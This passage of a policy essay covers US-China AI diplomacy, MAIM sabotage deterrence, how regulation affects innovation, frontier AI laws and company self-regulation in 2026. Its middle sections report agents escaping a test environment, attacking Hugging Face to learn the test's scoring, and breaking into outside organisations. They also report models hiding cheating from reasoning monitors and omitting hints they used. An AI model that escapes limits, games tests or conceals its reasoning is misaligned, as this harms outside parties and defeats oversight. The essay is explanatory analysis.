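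The risk of acting on a false alarm depends heavily on how well people check it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country's warning system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious false alarm each day, which gives about a 31 per cent chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). If officers wrongly accept one false alarm in a hundred, the yearly chance of acting on one is about 0.4 per cent. If they have less time and accept one in ten, it rises to about 3.6 per cent. Both cases would satisfy the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it, because a person is involved in each.

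There is still little evidence that AI itself is likely to cause such a crisis. War on the Rocks mentions research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. Small changes in wording can reverse how a model behaves in a simulation, so these results are weak evidence of how a real president's adviser would use a model's advice. A more worrying case came in the spring of 2026. War on the Rocks reports that, while American forces were operating against Iran, AI produced a false intelligence report that almost led to war with China. Liao says that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and he wants them to develop these before an accident happens.

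Since 2014, states have met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. They meet under a 1980 convention that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons, and they decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Most governments want binding rules. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for more talks. In November 2025, 156 states supported a similar resolution in committee, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

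The Geneva negotiators had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an agreement, and their work was due before a review conference that November. A new protocol to the convention takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so no treaty rule specific to autonomous weapons can be in force by the end of the year. The general laws of war still apply to anyone who uses these weapons.

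Negotiators have disagreed over definitions as much as principles. In 2022 China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, by which it meant, among other things, lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. Few generals would want such a weapon. American policy since 2012 has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each target. The Shenzhen understanding would require much more than either policy under Bessent's broader wording, but neither army would have to change much under his narrower one.

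### Deterrence by sabotage

In their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way for states to restrain each other without having to trust one another. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They called the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

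Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a country that is behind in AI has good reason to stop its rival from building superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it controls the system, and the result may be a disaster for everyone if it doesn't. The country behind can probably stop the project, because frontier training needs huge data centres with a great deal of power and cooling. A leader that expects this gains nothing by rushing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already roughly the situation between the great powers, and they want to make it more stable.

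Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a range of attacks of increasing severity. A state would begin by spying on the rival project. It might then use hackers or insiders to spoil a training run in a way that looked like an ordinary fault. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, similarly damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while operators saw normal readings. If covert sabotage failed, the state could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. To keep such a conflict limited, they suggest that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and accept some form of inspection.

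The threat works only if a government can see much of what its rival is doing. It has to know where the main data centres are, which is fairly easy to find out, and whether AI there is close to improving itself without human help. The second is hard to tell, because satellites can show a building and its power lines but not the program running inside. The leading state must also know roughly what would provoke an attack so that it can avoid doing it.

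Nuclear deterrence is simpler because a missile attack is unmistakable and a country retaliates only after it has suffered one. The fear of this punishment prevents the attack. Under MAIM, a country would have to strike on the strength of a forecast, before its rival had done any harm, which is closer to a preventive attack than to retaliation.

The two kinds of deterrence also need different things to be vulnerable. Nuclear deterrence depends on neither country being able to protect its cities or destroy all of the other's missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to limit their defences, partly because each feared that the other might become well enough protected to risk an attack. MAIM requires data centres to stay vulnerable, but every government has reason to protect its own, and no treaty stops it. Plan A tries to solve this by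 placing each country's data centres where that country cannot defend them, but only as part of a detailed agreement.

### Would the threat work?

The most damaging criticism concerns timing. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2025 that the trigger for sabotage would have to come well before the point of danger, because a government needs time to notice, decide and act. A trigger as late as full recursive self-improvement might leave no time. But an early trigger would forbid work that companies already do. AI already helps write code and run experiments at the leading laboratories, and METR attributes much of Anthropic's recent speed-up to it. There may be no obvious moment at which such work becomes a threat to another country's survival.

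Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that governments could monitor each other's projects well enough, or disable them reliably enough, for the threat of sabotage to produce stability. Poor monitoring would lead governments to attack harmless projects as well as miss dangerous ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of a rival's large projects are bids for dominance, and that spies identify 90 per cent of those but also raise false alarms about 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, they would report 45 real bids and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of attacks based on those reports would hit projects that were not bids for dominance. These figures are invented, but the same problem will arise whenever real bids are rare.

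Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to their critics in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that governments would not need perfect knowledge of a rival's work, because a frontier project employs many people who use ordinary phones and laptops, and a capable intelligence service should learn a lot about it. They also said that the case for MAIM depends on states' incentives, not on a close likeness to nuclear deterrence, and that the other ways to restrain a rival looked worse. The point about spying is persuasive for now, because AI companies are generally not secure enough to keep out a determined state. But a government that took the threat of sabotage seriously would tighten security, and its rival would then know less.

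Sabotage might also cause only a short delay. If a country's compute were growing fourfold a year, destroying half of it would set the country back about six months, and destroying three-quarters would set it back a year, as long as new chips kept arriving at the planned rate. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power. If so, it could lose over 90 per cent of that power and still be level with China. China would have to attack repeatedly or use the delay to negotiate. Covert damage to a training run would be less provocative, but it might delay the victim by only weeks.

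An attack can also make its target more determined. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that it believed would help Saddam Hussein build nuclear weapons. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that the raid led Saddam to start a secret and more serious weapons programme. If an AI company were bombed, its government might similarly replace it with a military project under a mountain. A strike on American or Chinese soil would also risk a war between nuclear powers, and it might harm hospitals and banks that used the same data centre.

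An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, takes a bleaker view of any deterrence modelled on nuclear weapons. It argues that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain so much that each government would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other go first, a situation it calls the "suicide region". The argument holds if a government can only race or lose and the winner takes everything. But a government could also use sabotage to keep either country from launching, and critics of the race have good reasons to doubt that the winner would take everything. The essay does identify a real danger in MAIM, which is that the leading country, if it expected an attack on its data centres, might hurry to finish before the attack came.

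### What would slow either country down

Nothing Washington and Beijing have agreed so far limits how fast anyone builds AI. The Straits Times reported that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If the two armies follow the understanding on military decisions, it would slow some uses of AI in war but not its development. The joint guardrails could go further, but neither government could rely on a limit in them without some way to check that the other was complying.

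The dialogue might still affect the pace indirectly. If each government would slow down provided the other did, better information could help them do so. But that information would have to show what the other country was training, and early enough to respond. Sharing testing methods would not show this. Test results for unreleased models would come closer, although each government would have to believe that the other had not left out its best one.

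Sabotage could slow a project directly, but it is also the method most likely to make the race more dangerous. A government that fears an attack will hide and protect its data centres, which will leave its rival with worse information and make an attack on a harmless project more likely. This could happen even if nobody adopts MAIM as a policy, because a government may consider sabotage whenever it is frightened enough.

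The incident channel would matter more in that case than it does now. If the cooling failed at a large Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing might wonder whether Americans had caused it, and they might have little time to find out. Washington could issue a denial whether or not it was responsible, so the officials would have little reason to believe one unless they could check it against other evidence, such as the fault records of similar American data centres. Inspectors who monitored chips in both countries could supply some of that evidence, but they could also give each government a precise list of targets.

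## Can AI be kept under control without losing innovation?

Even if the United States and China never restrain each other, each government can regulate its own developers, but it must decide how early to do so. Acting too early may block useful work to prevent a harm that would never have happened, while waiting may let people become so dependent on the technology that it is hard to change. Legislators faced the same choice with factories, medicines and personal data, so there is some evidence of the drawbacks of early rules.

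### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. As Collingridge put it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people know enough, control has become slow and expensive.

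Late control is difficult partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people and institutions adjust to a technology, and that those with a stake in it then obstruct restrictions. A government that wanted to restrict AI in 2030 would face opposition from AI companies' investors and customers. Sometimes late control is impossible, because nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them.

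Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's arguments. Collingridge thought societies could respond to it by preferring technologies whose mistakes they could discover and correct cheaply, a quality he called corrigibility. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is more corrigible than one anyone can download, because the developer can repair or withdraw it.

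He also advised keeping several options open. According to Genus and Stirling, this advice favours many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI fits it poorly, since a handful of companies build it in enormous data centres. But the size of those data centres makes them easier to inspect, so breaking the industry into small units could make AI harder to control.

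### When early action is worth the cost

An invented example shows how the choice depends on the probability of harm. Suppose a technology may cause a harm of 50, in any unit of cost. A safeguard that costs 2 now would prevent 80 per cent of it. Waiting costs nothing unless the harm appears. A safeguard that costs 1 would then prevent only 20 per cent, because people have already built the technology into their work. If p is the probability of harm, the expected costs are:

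- acting early: 2 + (0.2 × 50)p = 2 + 10p
- waiting: (1 + 0.8 × 50)p = 41p

Acting early leads to a smaller average loss than waiting if 2 + 10p is less than 41p, which is true when the probability p is above 2/31, or about 6.5 per cent. At a probability of 2 per cent, the average loss is 0.8 from waiting and 2.2 from acting early. At 20 per cent, it is 8.2 from waiting and 4 from acting early.

If legislators misjudge the danger and their early safeguard prevents only 30 per cent of the harm, the threshold rises from 6.5 to 33 per cent. The size of the harm affects the threshold even more. If the harm were 5,000 instead of 50, acting early would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.07 per cent. Much of the disagreement about early AI rules arises because some people have faulty products in mind and others human extinction.

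The decision to act early also depends on who pays for the safeguard and who bears the harm. If the developer pays for either safeguard but bears only a tenth of the harm, it would save money by acting early only if the probability of harm were above 50 per cent. Between 6.5 and 50 per cent, society would want the early safeguard but the developer would not.

A government can also prepare without imposing the full safeguard. Suppose it spends 0.5 now on inspectors and reporting rules, and this lets a late safeguard prevent 60 per cent of the harm instead of 20 per cent. The expected cost is then 0.5 + 21p, the lowest of the three choices for any probability p between 2.5 and about 13.6 per cent.

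In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's early preference for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024, the company thought AI might help someone make a biological weapon or misbehave dangerously on its own, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He feared that a detailed law would create pointless work and miss the real risks. Laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents would produce evidence for better rules later. He now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory testing, and compares frontier models to aircraft, which must meet safety standards before they fly.

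The Institute for Progress (IFP) also favours preparation, with measures that impose little burden if automated AI research turns out to be safe. It suggests that officials set thresholds for dangerous research in advance and restrict the research only if developers cross them. This would avoid some unnecessary rules, but it works only if someone can measure the danger and the thresholds leave enough time to act. Amodei warns that AI can change completely in the several years Congress can take to pass a law.

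### What a threshold did to French firms

French companies with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, create a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to estimate how much such rules reduce innovation. A firm with 48 employees has less reason to invent something if success would make it grow to 50 or more.

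Aghion and colleagues combined tax and patent records for 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share of firms with patents dipped just below 50 employees. When exporters' foreign markets grew for reasons outside the firms' control, they patented more on average, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

In a model of the whole economy fitted to these patterns, the rules act like a tax of about 2.6 per cent on profits. They reduce total innovation by 5.7 per cent, which lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. All the lost innovation was incremental, meaning small improvements on what already existed. Firms were just as likely as before to produce radical inventions, perhaps because a firm that has to cross the threshold wants a gain large enough to justify crossing it.

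The lesson about thresholds also applies to AI, where laws often apply only above a certain amount of compute or revenue. A growing company might hold back to stay just under the limit, but the leading developers are already far above any such limit. The figure of 5.7 per cent applies much less well to AI because it concerns labour rules, whose cost grows with a firm's workforce, and excludes whatever the employees gained. A rule that prevented an AI disaster would also protect later innovation, and the French data include no comparable benefit.

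### Data protection and the missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a closer comparison, because it makes digital companies take precautions before anyone is harmed. Since May 2018, it has required companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between July 2016 and October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2 per cent. The number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell by nearly as much, so the missing apps were not all worthless. The paper estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

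A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) gives good reasons to think these figures are too high. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, then carried out its first large removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

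A survey by Janßen and colleagues suggests a smaller effect. One in seven of the 650 German developers they questioned had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had left the business, so it may understate the loss.

In *The impact of the EU General data protection regulation on product innovation*, Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2023) used surveys of German companies from 2011 to 2020 to compare firms whose managers said data protection affected their innovation with similar firms whose managers said it did not. They found no significant change in total innovation. But among affected firms, the share of sales from incremental innovations rose by 1.8 percentage points, while the share from radical ones fell by 0.9 points. They think the GDPR forced companies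 to organise their data better, which helped them improve existing products but left fewer resources for new ones.

This is the opposite of the French pattern, in which small improvements suffered and radical inventions did not. The effect of rules on innovation apparently depends a great deal on what they require. AI safety rules might affect innovation as the GDPR did if companies had to move their best researchers from new models to compliance. They might do less damage if they made companies keep better records of what their models do, since engineers can use those records to improve the models.

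The GDPR's effect on competition is also a warning for AI. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews studies of the law and finds mostly harm to companies, especially small ones, but mixed evidence on innovation. Johnson explains that the evidence is weak because researchers struggle to find unaffected companies for comparison, since the law covers most of Europe and many companies elsewhere follow it too. AI rules will create the same difficulty, because frontier developers sell largely the same models around the world.

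### Can rules encourage innovation?

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that a well-designed environmental rule can push companies to innovate in ways that benefit both them and the environment, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. For example, a company may overlook a cheaper process until a pollution limit makes its engineers look for one. Blind and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, with more support for benefits in the long run than in the short run.

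American rules on sulphur dioxide, a pollutant from coal power stations, show how the design of regulation can affect innovation. Before 1990, new plants had to install equipment that removed a fixed share of the gas, and owners gained nothing by removing more. The economist David Popp found in 2003 that inventors in those years made the equipment cheaper but not more effective. After Congress introduced tradable pollution permits in 1990, owners could profit from every extra tonne they removed, and inventors began to make the equipment more effective.

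An AI law that required only a particular test would similarly encourage companies to pass that test at the lowest cost. Rewarding them for lower risk would be better, but nobody can yet measure misalignment as reliably as a power station can measure its sulphur dioxide emissions. Until someone can, legislators will probably have to regulate companies' procedures, and any benefit to innovation will be smaller.

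Little research has examined how AI rules themselves affect innovation, and the results conflict. The number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States after the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Founders may have feared the rules, but the data end in 2023, after the mostly American boom that followed ChatGPT had begun. Research on medical AI found no lasting change in most measures of innovation after the EU announced the Act. Neither result can show the effect of the rules in force, because none of the Act's duties applied before February 2025.

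### The safeguards now in law

Several laws now require frontier developers to take precautions before any harm has occurred. The table gives their main duties and starting dates.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties before harm occurs | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
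| **California's SB 53** | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and, before release, a summary of risk assessments | January 2026 |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish and follow a safety framework | January 2027 |

The European threshold is about half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4's training compute, so every current frontier model should exceed it. California imposes its fullest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Amodei lists a third state law, Illinois's SB 315 from early 2026, as similar transparency legislation.

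Since February 2025, the EU Act has also banned some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. For high-risk uses such as hiring, it makes technical control a legal duty by requiring companies to manage risks and let a person override or stop the system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late and companies complained about the burden. In July 2026, the EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

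These laws differ widely in their power. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The EU can fine a model's developer up to 3 per cent of its annual global revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model. None of the three laws in the table requires developers to get official approval before release, as drug companies and aircraft makers must.

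The state laws allow fairly slow reporting. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical incident unless people are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. The laws also focus on models that companies release, whereas some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests. California asks large developers to report their assessments of the risks from internal use. But its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an AI agent that broke into another company and did little damage.

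### When agents left their test environment

Unreleased OpenAI models did something very similar in July 2026 during a test of their cyber abilities. Many copies worked together to escape a closed test environment, took over a group of OpenAI's computers, and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, as IFP recounts.

METR published an independent investigation of the incident on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought the main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. The agents were therefore probably pursuing a distorted version of their assigned goal, which was to do well in the test, but not by any means available.

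OpenAI's monitoring also failed. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its own report, OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. People can't correct or stop a system if they don't know what it is doing, so this delay is at least as serious a failure of technical control as the escape.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. Some of these tests dated back to April.

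In all these tests, developers had asked the models to break into computer systems, and the agents failed to respect the limits. An AI system that only summarises documents has far fewer chances to do such damage. The incidents also caused much less harm than Amodei fears from a future swarm. But the people running these tests knew more about the models than any customer would, and their security measures still failed. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that developers can't yet reliably control large groups of capable agents.

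### Reading a model's reasoning

Engineers could notice misbehaviour sooner by having a second model monitor the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a monitor caught 95 per cent of a model's cheating on programming tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could read only the model's actions and answers.

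The same researchers then tried training the model to stop writing about cheating. With too much of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning, which made the monitor much less useful. A developer could therefore make a model look safer while making it harder to control.

Models may also leave out part of the explanation without any such training. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better or worse. The questions were also fairly easy, so models could answer them without much written reasoning. On harder tasks they may need to write more down, so a monitor could still catch plans for a complicated attack.

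In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning. Companies might train models to use shorter, less readable reasoning because it costs less, or adopt designs that reason without words. They would gain speed or ability but give up technical control. A company that kept readable reasoning while its rivals abandoned it would bear the "safety tax" alone.

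### AI that does safety research

Using AI for safety research may be the best hope of improving technical control quickly. IFP describes an Anthropic project in which AI models proposed and tested solutions to an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent over five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent in a similar time. If this works for other safety problems, capable models could help safety research keep up with AI development.

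The experiment had only two human researchers, so it is weak evidence of how AI compares with safety researchers in general. The project also had a score that showed whether an idea worked. Many important safety questions lack one, including whether a model will still behave well once it has more power than its developers. IFP notes in another context that progress on problems with checkable answers may not transfer to messier ones. As Scher and colleagues warned, nobody could trust the results if the model doing the research were misaligned.

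AI is also getting better at the research that makes models more capable. In another Anthropic experiment that IFP describes, Anthropic's models now far outperform people at speeding up AI training in the same amount of time. A company can use the same models and chips for safety research or for capability research. AI will help safety catch up only if developers devote enough of it to safety, and models of AI races suggest they will not do so under strong competition.

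### When safety work helps innovation

Safety work helps innovation most directly when it makes a product do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 on people's judgements of its answers, a method that safety researchers had helped develop. Reviewers preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method later helped make ChatGPT useful to the public.

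Other safeguards compete with innovation for resources at first but need fewer as they improve. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. The success rate of these attempts fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but running the model took nearly 24 per cent more compute. By January 2026 the company had developed a version that needed only about 1 per cent more. This resembles the Porter hypothesis, although Anthropic developed the more efficient filters without a law requiring them. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would give the others a reason to look for similar savings.

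Safety can also protect innovation from the reaction to an accident. IFP fears that if AI caused serious harm, frightened politicians would pass crude measures, such as a ban on data centres, that would stop useful work as well as dangerous work. This is a forecast, and the White House Accord that followed the Hugging Face incident is only voluntary. But the incident did lead OpenAI to pause some of its training. A company that prevents such failures may lose less time than one that has to stop and repair its controls.

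Safety and innovation conflict most when a company must choose whether to use the same chips and staff for safety work or for a more capable model, especially if a rival is about to overtake it. IFP proposes that if automated AI research became too dangerous, developers should move resources from it to safety research, defences against misuse, or new applications of existing models. Frontier models would then improve more slowly, but the public might not lose much innovation, since people have barely begun to use the models that already exist.

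How much the public would lose depends on what else is slowing innovation. Amodei expects some of AI's greatest benefits to come from medicine, but says a potential drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A single 90-day wait before a developer used a new model for AI research would be only about 3 per cent of that time. Repeated waits would add up, and would matter more if regulators accepted AI simulations in place of some slow experiments, as Amodei wants. For now, faster drug approval would probably do more to speed up new treatments than removing the 90-day wait.

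## Do AI companies prevent harm on their own, and does the public think so?

American law still leaves most decisions about precautions to the companies that build frontier AI. Much therefore depends on self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules.

People who say AI can prevent its own harms may mean that companies restrain themselves, for example by holding back a model that does badly in safety tests. They may also mean that AI systems check themselves or each other, as when a model refuses to help with a weapon or a second model monitors the first one's reasoning. But the company decides whether to run a monitor and how to respond to its warnings, so these checks work only as well as the company wants them to.

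### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

| Step | What came before it | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| **February:** Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | No incident | By comparing the old and new policies |
| **August:** OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents attacked Hugging Face | Mainly through OpenAI's statements |
| **August:** Anthropic pauses cyber tests and riskier training | Its models broke into three organisations | Mainly through Anthropic's statements |
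| **September:** OpenAI pauses most work on its best models | An agent got round internet restrictions | Mainly through OpenAI's statements |
| **September:** OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | The missing release was visible, but the tests were not |
| **November:** Anthropic postpones its next training run | No incident | Partly through its share prospectus |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is the industry's best-known example of self-regulation. It requires extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company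 would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, though Anthropic can defend the change with the usual arguments against one company stopping alone. The new policy would require Anthropic to pause mainly when it has a long lead, which would let it stop for a while without losing first place. Its best public model only ties with OpenAI's, so the policy would probably not require a pause today.

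The pauses in August followed real break-ins. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. The pause applied to its latest models and to training meant to prepare them for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, still reached its first customers on 3 September. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

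OpenAI's next pause followed a less serious event. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of software tools by its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something its agents had already done, though in the first it stopped the agent before it did any known damage.

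The best example of a company preventing harm is probably OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release. No customer had used the model, and OpenAI gave up a launch in a close race. By early December it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, after again deciding for itself whether the model was safe enough.

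Holding back a release gives limited protection, because the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Outlook India reports that when Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, he added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse by customers, but not from an agent that escapes during a test.

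Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next training run was different because it affected a model that did not yet exist. The company also limited internal use of a model it had already built while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also reports that, before using a major new algorithm in training, Anthropic now assesses whether the algorithm is safe and whether people can still monitor the model. If Anthropic keeps doing this, it could reject a more efficient design that made a model's reasoning unreadable, even if its rivals adopted that design.

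Over these months, the companies began to act earlier. In August they responded to break-ins, and in September to a near miss and a bad test result. Anthropic's delay in November wasn't prompted by any incident. This is encouraging, but the July attack had frightened the whole industry, and the caution may fade as people forget it. Outsiders also hear mostly about the precautions that companies choose to announce. If a company ignored a worrying test and nothing went wrong, the public might never find out.

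### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Accord is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

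1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
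4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to develop common standards and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

None of this is legally enforceable. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. In June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme under which government officials would examine frontier models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees the Accord as a move in the other direction, towards corporate self-policing.

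The outside auditor is the most useful part, but the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow set of tests. Publicly traded companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, but the law requires them to publish audited accounts, and regulators set auditing standards. Under the Accord, the auditor's reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to share them with the public or the government.

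On 3 December government officials met the signatories and set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim to" meet by that date to review compliance. These deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since a journalist can ask in January whether each company has an auditor, though it will be harder to find out whether the auditor is any good.

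The Accord was partly a reaction to harm, and its clause about hacking closely matches what happened that summer. It could still prevent the next incident if the controls work. But four signatories kept releasing new models that autumn, before any deadline for minimum standards. As Gan points out, the Accord also sets no limit on speed.

Even Amodei, who signed it, wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the line in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and calls it conclusive.

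### What Americans think of the companies

Most Americans agree with Amodei on this. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 73 per cent said AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, taken from 16 to 18 September, people tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. They thought companies and the government should share the responsibility, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports.

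Other pollsters have asked about trust, which is not quite the same thing, because someone could distrust an executive's motives and still think that the company's engineers test their models well. In a Quinnipiac University poll published after the Accord, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to an Egyptian news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In December 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters more precisely whether they trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Only 8 per cent of Democrats, 9 per cent of independents and 18 per cent of Republicans did, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). The group campaigns for AI regulation, so its figures deserve some caution, but they agree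 with the other polls.

Some polls also measured how safely people expect AI systems themselves to behave. Most people in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though even more worried about people using AI to harm others. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. None of these questions covered whether one AI system could reliably police another. People who distrust a model that acts alone might still welcome a second model that watches it.

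### Rules from a government they distrust

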